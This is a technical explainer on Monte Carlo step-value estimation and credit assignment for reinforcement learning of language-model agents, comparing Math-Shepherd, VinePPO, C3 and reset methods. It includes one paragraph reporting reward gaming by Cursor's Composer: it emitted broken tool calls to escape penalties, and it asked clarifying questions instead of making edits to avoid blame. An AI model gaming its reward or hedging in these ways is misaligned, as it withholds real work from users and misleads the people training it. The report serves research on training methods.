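# Monte Carlo step-value estimation when deployment states cannot be reset

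## What is a step value, and why would anyone estimate it from deployment?

Monte Carlo step-value estimation is a method for judging the individual steps of a language model's work on a task. A trainer returns the model to the point just after a step, lets it finish the task several times and counts the successes. If eight attempts continue from the same half-finished maths solution and six reach the right answer, the estimated value of the last step written is 6/8, or 0.75. Math-Shepherd and VinePPO, two methods from research on mathematical reasoning, work this way. The method depends on restoring the task to its state just after the step. That seems easy for a maths solution, which is only text, but it is much harder for an agent (a language model that works through tools such as databases, command lines and email) dealing with a real company's records and a real customer.

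### Training on the final outcome

After a language model has learned to imitate text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that behaviour with high scores becomes more likely. The score often arrives only at the end. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets out this case for agents. The full record of one attempt is a trajectory, or run:

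$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$$

Here $o_0$ is the task, $a_t$ is the agent's output at turn $t$ (a message or a tool call), and $o_{t+1}$ is what the agent receives in response. The agent gets a single reward $R(\tau)$ after its last action and zero for every earlier action. Training aims to maximise $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, the average final reward over the runs that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces.

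A widely used algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), runs the same task $G$ times and compares each run with the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = R(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R(\tau_j)$$

Every token in run $i$ (a token is a word or a piece of one) then receives the same credit $\hat{A}_i$. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how such methods assign credit, points out that a wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. This imprecision is small for a grade-school maths problem, which takes 200 to 800 tokens in one turn, but agents in one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run.

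Outcome training still works on average. Over enough runs, a harmful step will turn up more often in failures than in successes, and training will discourage it. But that can take a great many runs. For 100 turns with a pass-or-fail reward, Zhang suggests that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly a hundred times worse than in the single-turn case. Later in the same survey, Zhang cautions that the variance also depends on the baseline and on how the actions' contributions vary together, so the hundredfold figure is at best a rule of thumb.

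A model can also get better at finishing tasks without getting better at the individual steps. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that multi-turn training does not consistently improve the quality of single actions, and that its advantage appears mostly in error states and late in long runs. Agents with this profile have learned to recover from mistakes, which helps little when a mistake cannot be undone. The paper raises this concern about financial and database operations.

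### The refund example

For example, a support agent handles a billing complaint. It can query the company's order database, send email, and run code in a sandbox, which is its own isolated machine. Its reward is 1 if the case is still closed a week after the refund and 0 if the customer has reopened it. The last column shows the chance, from each point, that the case ends well. These values are invented for illustration.

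| Step | What happens | What changes | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the complaint | Text | 0.60 |
| 2 | It looks up the order in the company database | Text | 0.62 |
| 3 | It runs a script in its sandbox and finds a double charge | Text, sandbox | 0.85 |
| 4 | It emails the customer, but words the message badly | Text, customer | 0.70 |
| 5 | The customer replies the next day | Text, customer | 0.75 |
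| 6 | The agent issues the refund | Text, database, customer | 0.90 |
| A week later | The case is still closed | | Reward: 1 |

The state at any moment is everything that bears on what happens next, whether or not anyone has recorded it. In this example it has four parts:

$$s_t = (h_t, m_t, d_t, c_t)$$

The text $h_t$ contains the complaint, the agent's own messages and the output of its tools so far. The sandbox $m_t$ holds files and running processes. Other staff and programs change the company's database $d_t$ while the agent works. The customer $c_t$ has a memory and a mood, and their bank may already be disputing the charge.

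The agent directly sees only the text. It knows the database through the results of its queries and the customer through one email. A policy is the model treated as a rule for choosing its next action, $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$, and it depends on $h_t$ rather than $s_t$. The other three parts of the state still affect how the case ends.

### Value, action value and advantage

The value of a state is the expected final reward if a given policy carries on from there:

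$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R(\tau) \mid s_t = s\right]$$

A step value is the value of the state that a step leads to. The last column of the table lists these values, and the email in step 4 has a step value of 0.70. The value depends on the agent's policy, which the superscript $\pi$ denotes. A more capable agent might recover from a clumsy email in its next message, so the same state would be worth more than 0.70 for that agent. Values therefore go out of date as training changes the policy.

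The action value is the expected final reward on taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R(\tau) \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

When a model only writes text, the next state is the old text with the new token appended, so $Q$ for the action equals $V$ for that state (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). With tools, an action can lead to many states, and $Q$ is the average of their values. Suppose the script in step 3 had an even chance of finding a double charge, and the value of the case would be 0.85 if it found one and 0.55 if it found nothing. Running the script was then worth 0.70, and the remaining 0.15 of the rise to 0.85 came from what the script happened to find.

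The advantage is how much an action changes the expected reward compared with the state before it:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

For the script this is 0.70 − 0.62 = 0.08, even on a day when the script finds nothing. Zhang likewise says credit methods should account for the fact that an action can look useless in hindsight and still have been the best choice given the information the agent had.

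Advantages are what a training algorithm would ideally use. Yang and colleagues give the rule for improving a policy, in which each action's probability moves in proportion to its action value:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

$Q$ is unknown, so the simplest algorithms use the run's final reward instead. This estimate is right on average but very noisy, and replacing $Q$ with the advantage reduces the noise. In the refund case, if a group of similar runs succeeds 60% of the time, GRPO gives every token in this successful run a credit of 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, including the tokens in the badly worded email. The changes down the table's last column also add up to 0.40, but each step gets its own share, and the email's is −0.15.

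To fill in that column, a trainer would start several rollouts, fresh runs of the policy to the end of the task, from the same intermediate state. This is branching, and the average over $K$ rollouts is the Monte Carlo estimate:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R\left(\tau^{(k)}\right), \quad \text{each } \tau^{(k)} \text{ starting from } s$$

### Why trainers want deployment runs

Most reinforcement learning for agents takes place in environments that developers build for the purpose, where restarting is easy. The argument for training in deployment instead is that these environments are imperfect copies of it, especially in how they simulate users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026), which describes how Cursor trains its coding model on live use, identifies modelling the user as the greatest difficulty. Developers can simulate a computer closely,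 but simulating a user introduces modelling error that training on real users avoids.

Deployment also supplies many outcomes that no test suite contains, such as whether a programmer keeps an edit or whether a customer comes back angry. Intercom's support agent Fin alone handles over two million conversations a week, according to VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*. Deployment includes long tasks too. Composer's users mostly respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours between pieces of feedback. They think the feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That would improve the quality of the reward but make credit assignment harder, since each judgment would have to cover more steps.

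### Systems that already learn from live use

Cursor's training cycle takes about five hours. The company serves a version of Composer to users, collects billions of tokens of interaction, converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues call the training objective noisy and say that progress needs large batches. They report no branching, which would mean continuing the same user's half-finished session twice. A comparison between two versions of the model assigns different users to each version.

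Two failures from the same account show how a live reward can give a step the wrong credit. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those runs carried no penalty. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor corrected the reward both times. A good estimate of the final outcome after each step would have shown that a broken call helped nobody, provided that the final outcome was a sound measure.

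*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own device. After each action, a judge model reads the user's reply or the tool's output and votes +1, −1 or 0. If the reply contains a correction, such as a remark that the agent should have checked a file first, the judge also turns it into a hint, and training moves the model toward what it would have written with that hint in view. The system does not branch, and each prompt in this live setting gets only one response. With no group to compare that response with, the system uses the judge's score directly as the advantage.

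This kind of score reflects what happens right after a step, not how the case ends. If the customer in the refund example answers the email with a polite thank-you, the judge will probably vote +1, even if the email's wording leads the customer to reopen the case a week later. The evidence is also indirect, because in the tests of the personal assistant another language model played the users, who brought school maths problems and style preferences. When three of these simulated users trained one model together, it met their preferences after about ten sessions on average. These tests show that the system learns from replies, but they don't show how well it works with real people.

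Intercom comes closest to the refund example. VentureBeat reports that the company built its reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes, including whether an issue was resolved or the customer was still frustrated. Fin now also has a model for multi-step support procedures, and Intercom trains its models on de-identified records of past interactions. *Announcing Fin Apex* calls this a "flywheel", in which use of the product helps train the next model. Neither Intercom nor VentureBeat explains how a final resolution is credited to earlier steps, and neither mentions branching.

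### Each state occurs once

A single run gives the same Monte Carlo estimate, with $K = 1$, for every state it passes through. The refund run ended with a reward of 1, so the estimate is 1 after the script, after the email and after the refund. The difference between neighbouring estimates is therefore zero. To tell the steps apart, a trainer needs other runs, ideally from the same states.

A deployed agent cannot return to an earlier state. Eight rollouts from the moment before the email would mean sending one customer eight emails, and the customer would read each new one after having seen the earlier ones. Each rollout would take more than a week, and several might pay out a refund. Grouping similar cases from different customers gives a weaker comparison. In their work with hosted environments and eight runs per task, Wang and colleagues found that a command-line agent's states do not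 cluster easily, so they grouped actions by their position in the run. In support cases, this could group unlike actions, since the fourth action may be an email in one case and a database query in another.

Trainers can still look for substitutes. A snapshot can bring back the sandbox, a simulator can play the customer, records of other runs can supply comparisons, and a scoring model trained elsewhere can predict the value without any rollout. When a substitute starts its rollouts from a state $\tilde{s}$ that differs from the original $s$, the error of the estimate has two parts:

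$$\hat{V}(\tilde{s}) - V(s) = \underbrace{\hat{V}(\tilde{s}) - V(\tilde{s})}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{V(\tilde{s}) - V(s)}_{\text{restoration error}}$$

Sampling error comes from using few rollouts, and more of them shrink it. With eight independent rollouts from before the email and eight from after it, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2, too large to detect the drop of 0.15. With a hundred on each side, it is about 0.06. More rollouts do not reduce restoration error, however. If the database already shows the refund when the agent resumes from the moment before the email, ten thousand rollouts will give a precise estimate of the wrong state's value. We therefore need to know whether any of the substitutes can replace the missing branches, and how large an error each one introduces.

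## How do Math-Shepherd and VinePPO estimate step values?

Math-Shepherd turns its success counts into labels for training a separate scoring model, while VinePPO uses its counts directly to compute advantages as it trains the policy. Both methods branch from intermediate states, an idea that comes from earlier work on simulated robots and video games.

### The vine scheme in TRPO

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, and described two ways of estimating action values for it. In the "single path" scheme, the policy runs from start to finish, and each action's estimate is the sum of the rewards that follow it. In the "vine" scheme, the policy first produces some ordinary runs. The trainer then picks a subset of the states visited, tries several actions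 from each, and follows every action with a short rollout that branches off the original run. The rollouts from one state can share the same sequence of random numbers, which further reduces the noise in the differences between them.

For the same number of action-value estimates, the vine scheme gives much less noisy advantages than the single-path scheme. But it needs many more simulator calls and requires resetting the system to arbitrary earlier states. Schulman and colleagues noted that such resets are usually possible only in simulation, whereas the single-path scheme needs none and can run on a physical robot.

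Better advantage estimates did not always produce higher scores. Both schemes solved all the simulated locomotion tasks. On seven Atari games, the vine scheme scored higher on Breakout (34.2 against 10.8) and Q*bert (7,732.5 against 1,973.5), tied on Pong and scored lower on the other four. But each result came from a single training run, and scores varied a lot between runs.

A trainer can branch a text solution without a simulator by re-feeding, which means giving the model the solution so far as a new prompt and letting it continue. Both methods below assume that re-feeding restores the earlier state.

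### Math-Shepherd turns continuations into labels

A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution. Earlier projects paid people to label the steps for training such models, which is expensive when the mathematics is hard. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labels with an automatic procedure:

1. A model writes solutions to problems with known answers, and the trainer splits each solution into steps.
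2. From the end of each step, a second model, the "completer", writes $N$ independent continuations. Wang, Li and colleagues used LLemma-7B, a model for mathematics, with $N = 8$.
3. A program checks the final answers and counts the correct ones, $c$.
4. The count gives the step a label, and a process reward model learns to predict the labels from the problem and the solution so far.

They considered two kinds of label:

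$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{c}{N}$$

The soft label is a Monte Carlo estimate of the step value. The hard label records only whether any continuation succeeded, so it depends heavily on how many continuations the completer generated. If a continuation from a step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a positive hard label is $1-(1-p)^N$, where $N$ is the number of continuations. For $p = 0.1$, this is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. More continuations make the soft label more precise, but they also make a positive hard label more likely for any step that leaves some chance of success.

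Wang, Li and colleagues found signs of this when they hand-labelled 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With four continuations per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. Agreement fell as $N$ grew, which they attributed to false positives, while the soft labels moved closer to the human ones. They still trained on hard labels, because these fitted a standard language-modelling set-up and the resulting scorers performed about as well as those trained on soft labels.

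Label quality also depended on the completer. Larger completers produced better labels, and a completer that had not trained on the questions produced much worse ones. A Math-Shepherd label therefore estimates the completer's chance of finishing the solution correctly, which may differ from that of the model that wrote the earlier steps.

Wang, Li and colleagues first used the process reward model to choose among 256 candidate solutions to each problem, rating each solution by its lowest-scoring step. With candidates from DeepSeek-67B, this method reached 93.3% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 92.6% for a model trained to score whole solutions and 88.2% for a majority vote. On 500 problems from MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the three methods reached 47.0%, 45.3% and 45.4%, respectively.

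Wang, Li and colleagues also used the step scores as rewards in PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Mistral-7B improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With rewards for whole solutions, it reached only 81.8% and 31.3%. After the step-reward training, choosing MATH answers with the process reward model alone worked slightly worse than a majority vote (41.1% against 42.3%). They suspected that the unchanged reward model was no longer good enough for the improved policy.

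### VinePPO estimates values for the current policy

PPO normally trains a second network alongside the policy to predict the value of each state. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, removed this value network and ran rollouts instead. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes eight solutions to each question, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0.
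2. The trainer divides each solution into reasoning steps. At each boundary, it re-feeds the text so far to the current policy and samples $K$ rollouts, nine by default. Their average reward is $\hat{V}(s_t)$.
3. The trainer computes an advantage for each step from the estimates on either side of it.
4. Every token in the step receives that advantage, and PPO updates the policy on the original solutions. The extra rollouts serve only to estimate values.

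The formula for the advantage is:

$$\hat{A}(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,\hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

Here $r$ is any reward at this step, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. VinePPO uses no discount ($\gamma = 1$), and the reward is zero until the last step. For every step before the last, the advantage is therefore the difference between successive estimates, $\hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$. For the last step, it is the actual reward minus the estimate for the state before that step.

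The formula suits text, where each action leads to exactly one next state. A tool call can have several possible results, so the formula's estimate also includes the luck of which one occurred. On the run in the refund example, it would credit the script with the full rise from 0.62 to 0.85, although the script's advantage was only 0.08. The estimate is still right on average over the script's possible results, but it is noisier on any one run.

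Zhang's survey writes the VinePPO advantage differently, as $R(\tau) - V(s_t)$, the final reward of the original run minus the value before the step. This is also right on average, but it includes luck from later in the run. In the refund example, the case ended well despite the badly worded email, so the survey's version gives the email 1 − 0.85 = +0.15, while the difference of successive values gives 0.70 − 0.85 = −0.15.

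*OPPO* (2026), a later paper on credit for individual tokens, states that the ideal advantages along a run of text always sum to $R - V_0$, the final reward minus the value at the start. This general rule explains why the changes in value in the refund table added up to 0.40.

### How many rollouts are enough?

Suppose that five of eight continuations succeed from the point before a step, and two of eight succeed from the point after it. The estimated advantage is:

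$$\hat{A} = \frac{2}{8} - \frac{5}{8} = -0.375$$

Each continuation either succeeds or fails, so the variance of a single result is $p(1-p)$, and averaging $K$ independent results divides it by $K$. The standard error of the difference is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{before}}(1-p_{\text{before}}) + p_{\text{after}}(1-p_{\text{after}})}{K}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.234 + 0.188}{8}} \approx 0.23$$

A rough 95% interval for the change in value runs from −0.83 to +0.08, so the step may have done no harm. If both true values were 0.5, a gap of three or more successes would still appear about one time in five. Math-Shepherd's hard labels would not show the apparent drop, because at least one continuation succeeds at each point, so both labels are 1.

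The error falls with the square root of $K$, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. If the true values were 0.625 and 0.25, the standard errors would be:

| Rollouts on each side | Standard error of the advantage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.23 |
| 32 | 0.11 |
| 128 | 0.06 |
| 256 | 0.04 |

Small effects take many more rollouts to detect. For a fall from 0.625 to 0.575 to be twice its standard error, a trainer would need about 770 rollouts on each side of the step. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in their sample of MATH solutions had little or no advantage over the step before, so nine rollouts will often provide little information about a particular step.

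Training can still work with such noisy estimates because it averages over many steps. The value estimate before a step comes from fresh rollouts that do not depend on the step taken, so subtracting it introduces no bias. Kazemnejad and colleagues state that the policy gradient is unbiased for any $K \geq 1$. When they compared one, three and nine rollouts with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, more rollouts gave higher accuracy, but even small numbers worked well. More rollouts made each round longer, but training as a whole converged sooner.

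### VinePPO's results and the test of value networks

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and MATH. They first tuned PPO extensively, then ran VinePPO with the same settings, changing only how it estimated advantages. VinePPO had higher final test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other baselines on both datasets, with a wider margin on MATH.

The extra rollouts made each round up to five times slower with RhoMath, the smaller model, and up to twice as slow with DeepSeekMath. But VinePPO needed far fewer updates, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with RhoMath and two-thirds of the time with DeepSeekMath. It also saved memory because it doesn't use a value network, which for a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 GB for its parameters and optimiser.

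To find out why PPO did worse, VinePPO compared PPO's value network with a more precise reference, the average of 256 rollouts at each reasoning step, which was treated as the true value. The standard error of this average is at most about 0.03, when the true value is 0.5. An estimate counted as correct if it came within 0.05 of the reference. For DeepSeekMath on MATH, the value network's accuracy started low and rose to about 65%, while VinePPO's stayed between 70% and 90%.

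The value network also made systematic errors, often giving high values to hopeless states and low values to good ones. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, and Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect this was because the text there looked less like the training data. VinePPO's errors shrank towards the end, probably because the outcome was more settled. In another test, the researchers sampled five next steps from the same point and checked which one each method rated highest. For most of training, the value network picked the best step barely more often than chance.

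The same network explained 70–90% of the variance in returns, so it looked well trained by this standard measure. But a network could achieve this by separating easy problems from hard ones and still rank the steps within one problem poorly.

Much of VinePPO's 70–90% accuracy must come from states where success or failure is nearly certain. With nine rollouts, the possible estimates are multiples of one-ninth, so a state whose true value is 0.5 can never get an estimate within 0.05 of that value. The reference values also came from re-feeding, so the test measures sampling error and could not detect an error that all re-fed rollouts shared.

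### A high value does not mean a correct step

A step value measures only the policy's chance of success from that point. A wrong step can therefore have a high value if the policy usually corrects the mistake, and a correct first step on a very hard problem can have a value near zero. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports research suggesting that correctness and value could be unrelated.

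The value also changes with the policy that runs the continuations. *ProAct* (2026) estimates values for game-playing agents, and a 4-billion-parameter model needs three to six seconds for each move. To save time, its rollouts use random moves instead of the model's, which allows more than 1,000 rollouts of the puzzle game 2048 in under three seconds. The estimate is precise, but it measures how well random play would do from that position.

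Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, tested how much the distinction between value and correctness matters in practice in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained process reward models on Monte Carlo labels, on a language model's judgement of each step and on human labels. The first test measured how often the answer was right when the reward model chose the best of eight solutions. In the second, ProcessBench, the reward model had to find the first wrong step or recognise that there was none. Its score balances accuracy on flawed solutions against accuracy on sound ones.

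| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human labels | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

On the Qwen data, Monte Carlo labels did best at picking answers, although majority vote did slightly better, at 66.2%. Human labels did best at finding errors, with the fewest samples. The comparison between Monte Carlo and judge labels is the cleanest because both were applied to the same solutions. The human labels came from a separate dataset, so part of their advantage may come from the solutions.

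These results help explain why Wang, Li and colleagues found that their automatic labels beat human ones on MATH. They measured how well a scorer picked final answers, a task on which Monte Carlo labels also did well in the Qwen comparison. The difference between Monte Carlo and human labels is clearest on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. On such solutions in ProcessBench, the Qwen team's model trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error 3.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for its model trained on human labels.

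Zhang and colleagues also tried different cut-offs for calling a step correct. Performance fell as they required more of the eight continuations to succeed, and the best rule was to accept a step if even one did. This is consistent with hard problems, where most continuations fail even from a sound step. They also found that Monte Carlo scorers were better at selecting answers with the last step's score, which already takes the whole solution into account, than with the lowest step score, which Math-Shepherd uses. With human and judge labels, the lowest step score worked better.

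To fix this, they kept only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, but a scorer trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the chance of eventual success, so that chance is closer to what the trainer wants. The refund agent's reward depends on whether the case stays closed, so a step that makes this more likely earns credit even if a careful reviewer would object to it. If the objection matters, the trainer has to include it in the reward or add a separate check.

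### Choosing where to branch

VinePPO's main drawback is that it branches at every step. A ten-step solution with nine rollouts from each starting point needs 90 extra rollouts. Later methods mostly try to branch more selectively. SPO, as Zhang's survey describes it, splits the reasoning where it passes from one subproblem to another and estimates one advantage for each segment, so it doesn't need an estimate for every token. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) returns to TRPO's vine sampling, with eight rollouts from each of two states per run. It suggests branching where the policy is most uncertain, where a value network makes its largest errors, or at even intervals. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge model to compare several runs and pick one segment that may have decided the outcome, then runs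 continuations only from the two ends of that segment.

Other researchers have returned to value networks. *TPPO* (2026) aims to improve credit assignment without extra rollouts by training these networks better. Yang and colleagues consider it an open question whether methods that combine observed outcomes with learned value predictions can beat purely Monte Carlo ones.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the branches themselves as training data. The method returns to a point within a failed solution and samples several new endings. It compares each ending's reward with the group's average, which is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value at the reset point, and trains only on the newly written text. One version, RRPO, picks the reset point at random. The other, SRPO, prompts the model to find its first mistake and resets to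 just before it.

Their theory explains why the choice of point should matter. Suppose only a fraction $p$ of the states the policy visits offer a clearly better action. An algorithm that could recognise those states would need only a fraction $p^2$ of the samples, and its guaranteed improvement per update would be about $1/p$ times as large. If one state in ten were improvable, it would need a hundredth of the samples. The result covers a single update and assumes the algorithm recognises these states perfectly.

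In the experiments, each method had about eight rollouts per problem. Random resets did about as well as GRPO, which does not branch. SRPO had the best result on seven of ten benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B and on six of ten with OLMo-3-7B. On coding problems, it learned two to three times faster than GRPO. But on the olympiad problems that supplied the training data, Qwen2.5-14B scored 25.5% after training with SRPO, 25.0% after training with GRPO, and 26.0% before either. Some other scores varied widely between training runs.

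Samanta and colleagues also checked how well the model found its own mistakes in the coding tasks, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the reference. About half of the resets landed at or before the first error, so the retained text was error-free. From those points, at least one of four new endings succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the retained text already contained an error.

All of these experiments used tasks with an automatic check on the result and a clear point to return to. Samanta and colleagues leave agents and multi-turn conversations to future work.

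## Does re-feeding the recorded text restore the earlier state?

Math-Shepherd and VinePPO both assume that re-feeding the recorded text restores the earlier state. This assumption is most likely to hold for maths solutions, which don't involve files, a database or a customer.

### When a re-run is exact

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, set out a condition for teams of language-model agents that cooperate through a shared written record, which they call the trace. In a small team, one agent might plan the solution to a maths problem and another carry it out. The trainer wants to go back to the plan, swap in a different one and see how the run would have ended. The re-run is exact if, for every message $a$ that the trainer might put in:

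$$\mathcal{L}(Y_{>u}, R \mid \mathrm{do}(a_u = a), \tau_{<u}) = \mathcal{L}(Y_{>u}, R \mid \mathrm{do}(a_u = a), S_u)$$

Here $u$ is the point in the run where the message goes in, $\tau_{<u}$ is the record up to that point, $S_u$ is the complete state, $Y_{>u}$ is all later messages, $R$ is the final reward and $\mathcal{L}$ denotes a probability distribution. The condition requires the later messages and final reward to have the same distribution given the record as given the complete state. A re-run need not repeat the original word for word. If re-runs are drawn from this distribution, averaging over them leaves sampling error but no restoration error.

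Zhang gives a similar result for comparing two actions. The average difference in reward is unbiased if the trainer restores the same effective state before each action and then uses the same policy, reward and treatment of randomness in both branches.

Chen and colleagues sort systems into three classes. In a recorded system, the trace contains everything that affects the outcome, and a reset restores it. In a resampled system, the trace lacks some random component, but the trainer can draw it afresh from its true distribution, which adds noise without bias. In a hidden-state system, something that affects the outcome is neither recorded nor resampled, so the guarantee no longer holds. A system belongs in this class unless someone has shown that it fits one of the other two.

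The four parts of the refund example fare differently:

| Part of the state | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Recorded | The log holds the complaint, the agent's messages and the tool outputs |
| Sandbox | Hidden, unless the trainer also saves it | The log holds the script's output but not the files and processes it left behind |
| Database | Hidden | The log holds the answers to the agent's queries but not the other records or later changes by staff |
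| Customer | Hidden | Nobody can draw a second reply from the same customer in the same frame of mind |

The trainer can resample the agent's later messages by sampling the policy as often as necessary. The trainer could resample the customer's reply only with a source of replies that had the right distribution.

Chen and colleagues would make a system recorded by logging every tool call with its inputs, outputs, software versions and side effects, along with the contents of any persistent memory and each decision about which agent acts next. In the refund case, the side effects are the difficult part, because a log can show that the agent sent an email but not every effect it had on the customer.

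### How C3 compares alternative messages

Chen and colleagues call their estimator C3, for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation. At each decision point, the policy writes $n$ alternative messages from the same context. The trainer continues each one $c$ times to the end of the task and averages the rewards to get $\hat{Q}_j$. The advantage of message $j$ is its average minus the average for the other messages:

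$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j}\hat{Q}_k$$

Suppose four plans, continued four times each, succeed 3, 2, 2 and 1 times. The first plan's advantage is 0.75 − (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.33. Leaving a message out of its own baseline keeps the estimate unbiased, since a good message would otherwise raise the average it is compared with. VinePPO compares the states before and after a step, while C3 compares alternative messages at the same point.

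For a given set of messages, the sampling variance of each advantage is:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{A}_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{c}\cdot\frac{n}{n-1}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single run's reward. With four plans, four continuations per plan and a 50% chance of success, the standard error is 0.29, so a single estimate is very rough. The formula has no term for the number of agents. Across six workflows with two to ten decision points, the observed variance was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted variance.

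Chen and colleagues then tested C3 against a critic, a model trained to predict values without running rollouts. Both ranked four alternative plans at decision points that the critic had not seen in training. The reference ranking came from 16 fresh continuations per plan. C3, using four continuations per plan, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference (1 means identical order, 0 means no relation), while the critic had 0.29. Two independent 16-continuation references correlated at only 0.73, so C3 was close to the highest score this test could show.

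Doubling and quadrupling the critic's training data did not close the gap. But the critic was a small text encoder, and its original training set had only 400 decision points, so the result doesn't rule out better critics. The critic also needed no rollouts at the points it scored.

Another shortcut is to delete an agent's message and see how much worse the team does. This changes what the later agents read, often to something the policy would never have produced, and the resulting error does not shrink with more rollouts. Chen and colleagues measured this error at 150 points in a three-agent team. At the 52 points where the message strongly influenced the final answer and the alternatives differed in estimated value, positive and negative errors nearly cancelled, averaging +0.02, but the average size of an error was 0.20.

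C3 also worked as a training signal. With generation limited to 512 tokens, a two-agent team trained with C3 reached 82.8% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 74.5% for the stronger of two baselines. Part of this gain may come from learning to fit the limit, because the untrained team scored 88.5% on the same problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Under the longer limit, C3 raised the average over four benchmarks from 63.0% to 65.3%, while MAPPO, which uses a critic, reached 64.2%. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO because each branch regenerates only the messages after the branching point.

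### Why the ranking fails at the start of a long chain

An estimator can be unbiased and still be useless for ranking. To check this, Chen and colleagues split each alternative's four continuations into two pairs and tested whether the pairs ranked the alternatives in the same order. This split-half reliability, measured at the first decision point of each workflow, fell from 0.64 in a two-agent chain to 0.01 in a ten-agent chain:

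| Workflow | Reliability | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-agent chain | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| 3-agent chain | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| 5-agent chain | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| 10-agent chain | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The signal $S$ is the variance of the alternatives' true values, and the noise $N$ is the sampling variance of a four-continuation average. Each half has only two continuations, which doubles the noise, so the expected reliability is:

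$$\frac{S}{S + 2N}$$

The formula gives a reliability of 0.63 for the two-agent chain and 0.03 for the ten-agent chain, close to the observed values. Noise was roughly twice as high in the ten-agent chain, but that alone would have lowered the reliability only to 0.44, while the weaker signal alone would have lowered it to 0.06. The first agent in the ten-agent chain merely restates the problem, and one restatement is about as good as another after nine more agents have worked on it. By the formula, the ten-agent chain would need roughly a hundred continuations per alternative in each half, instead of two, to match the two-agent chain's reliability.

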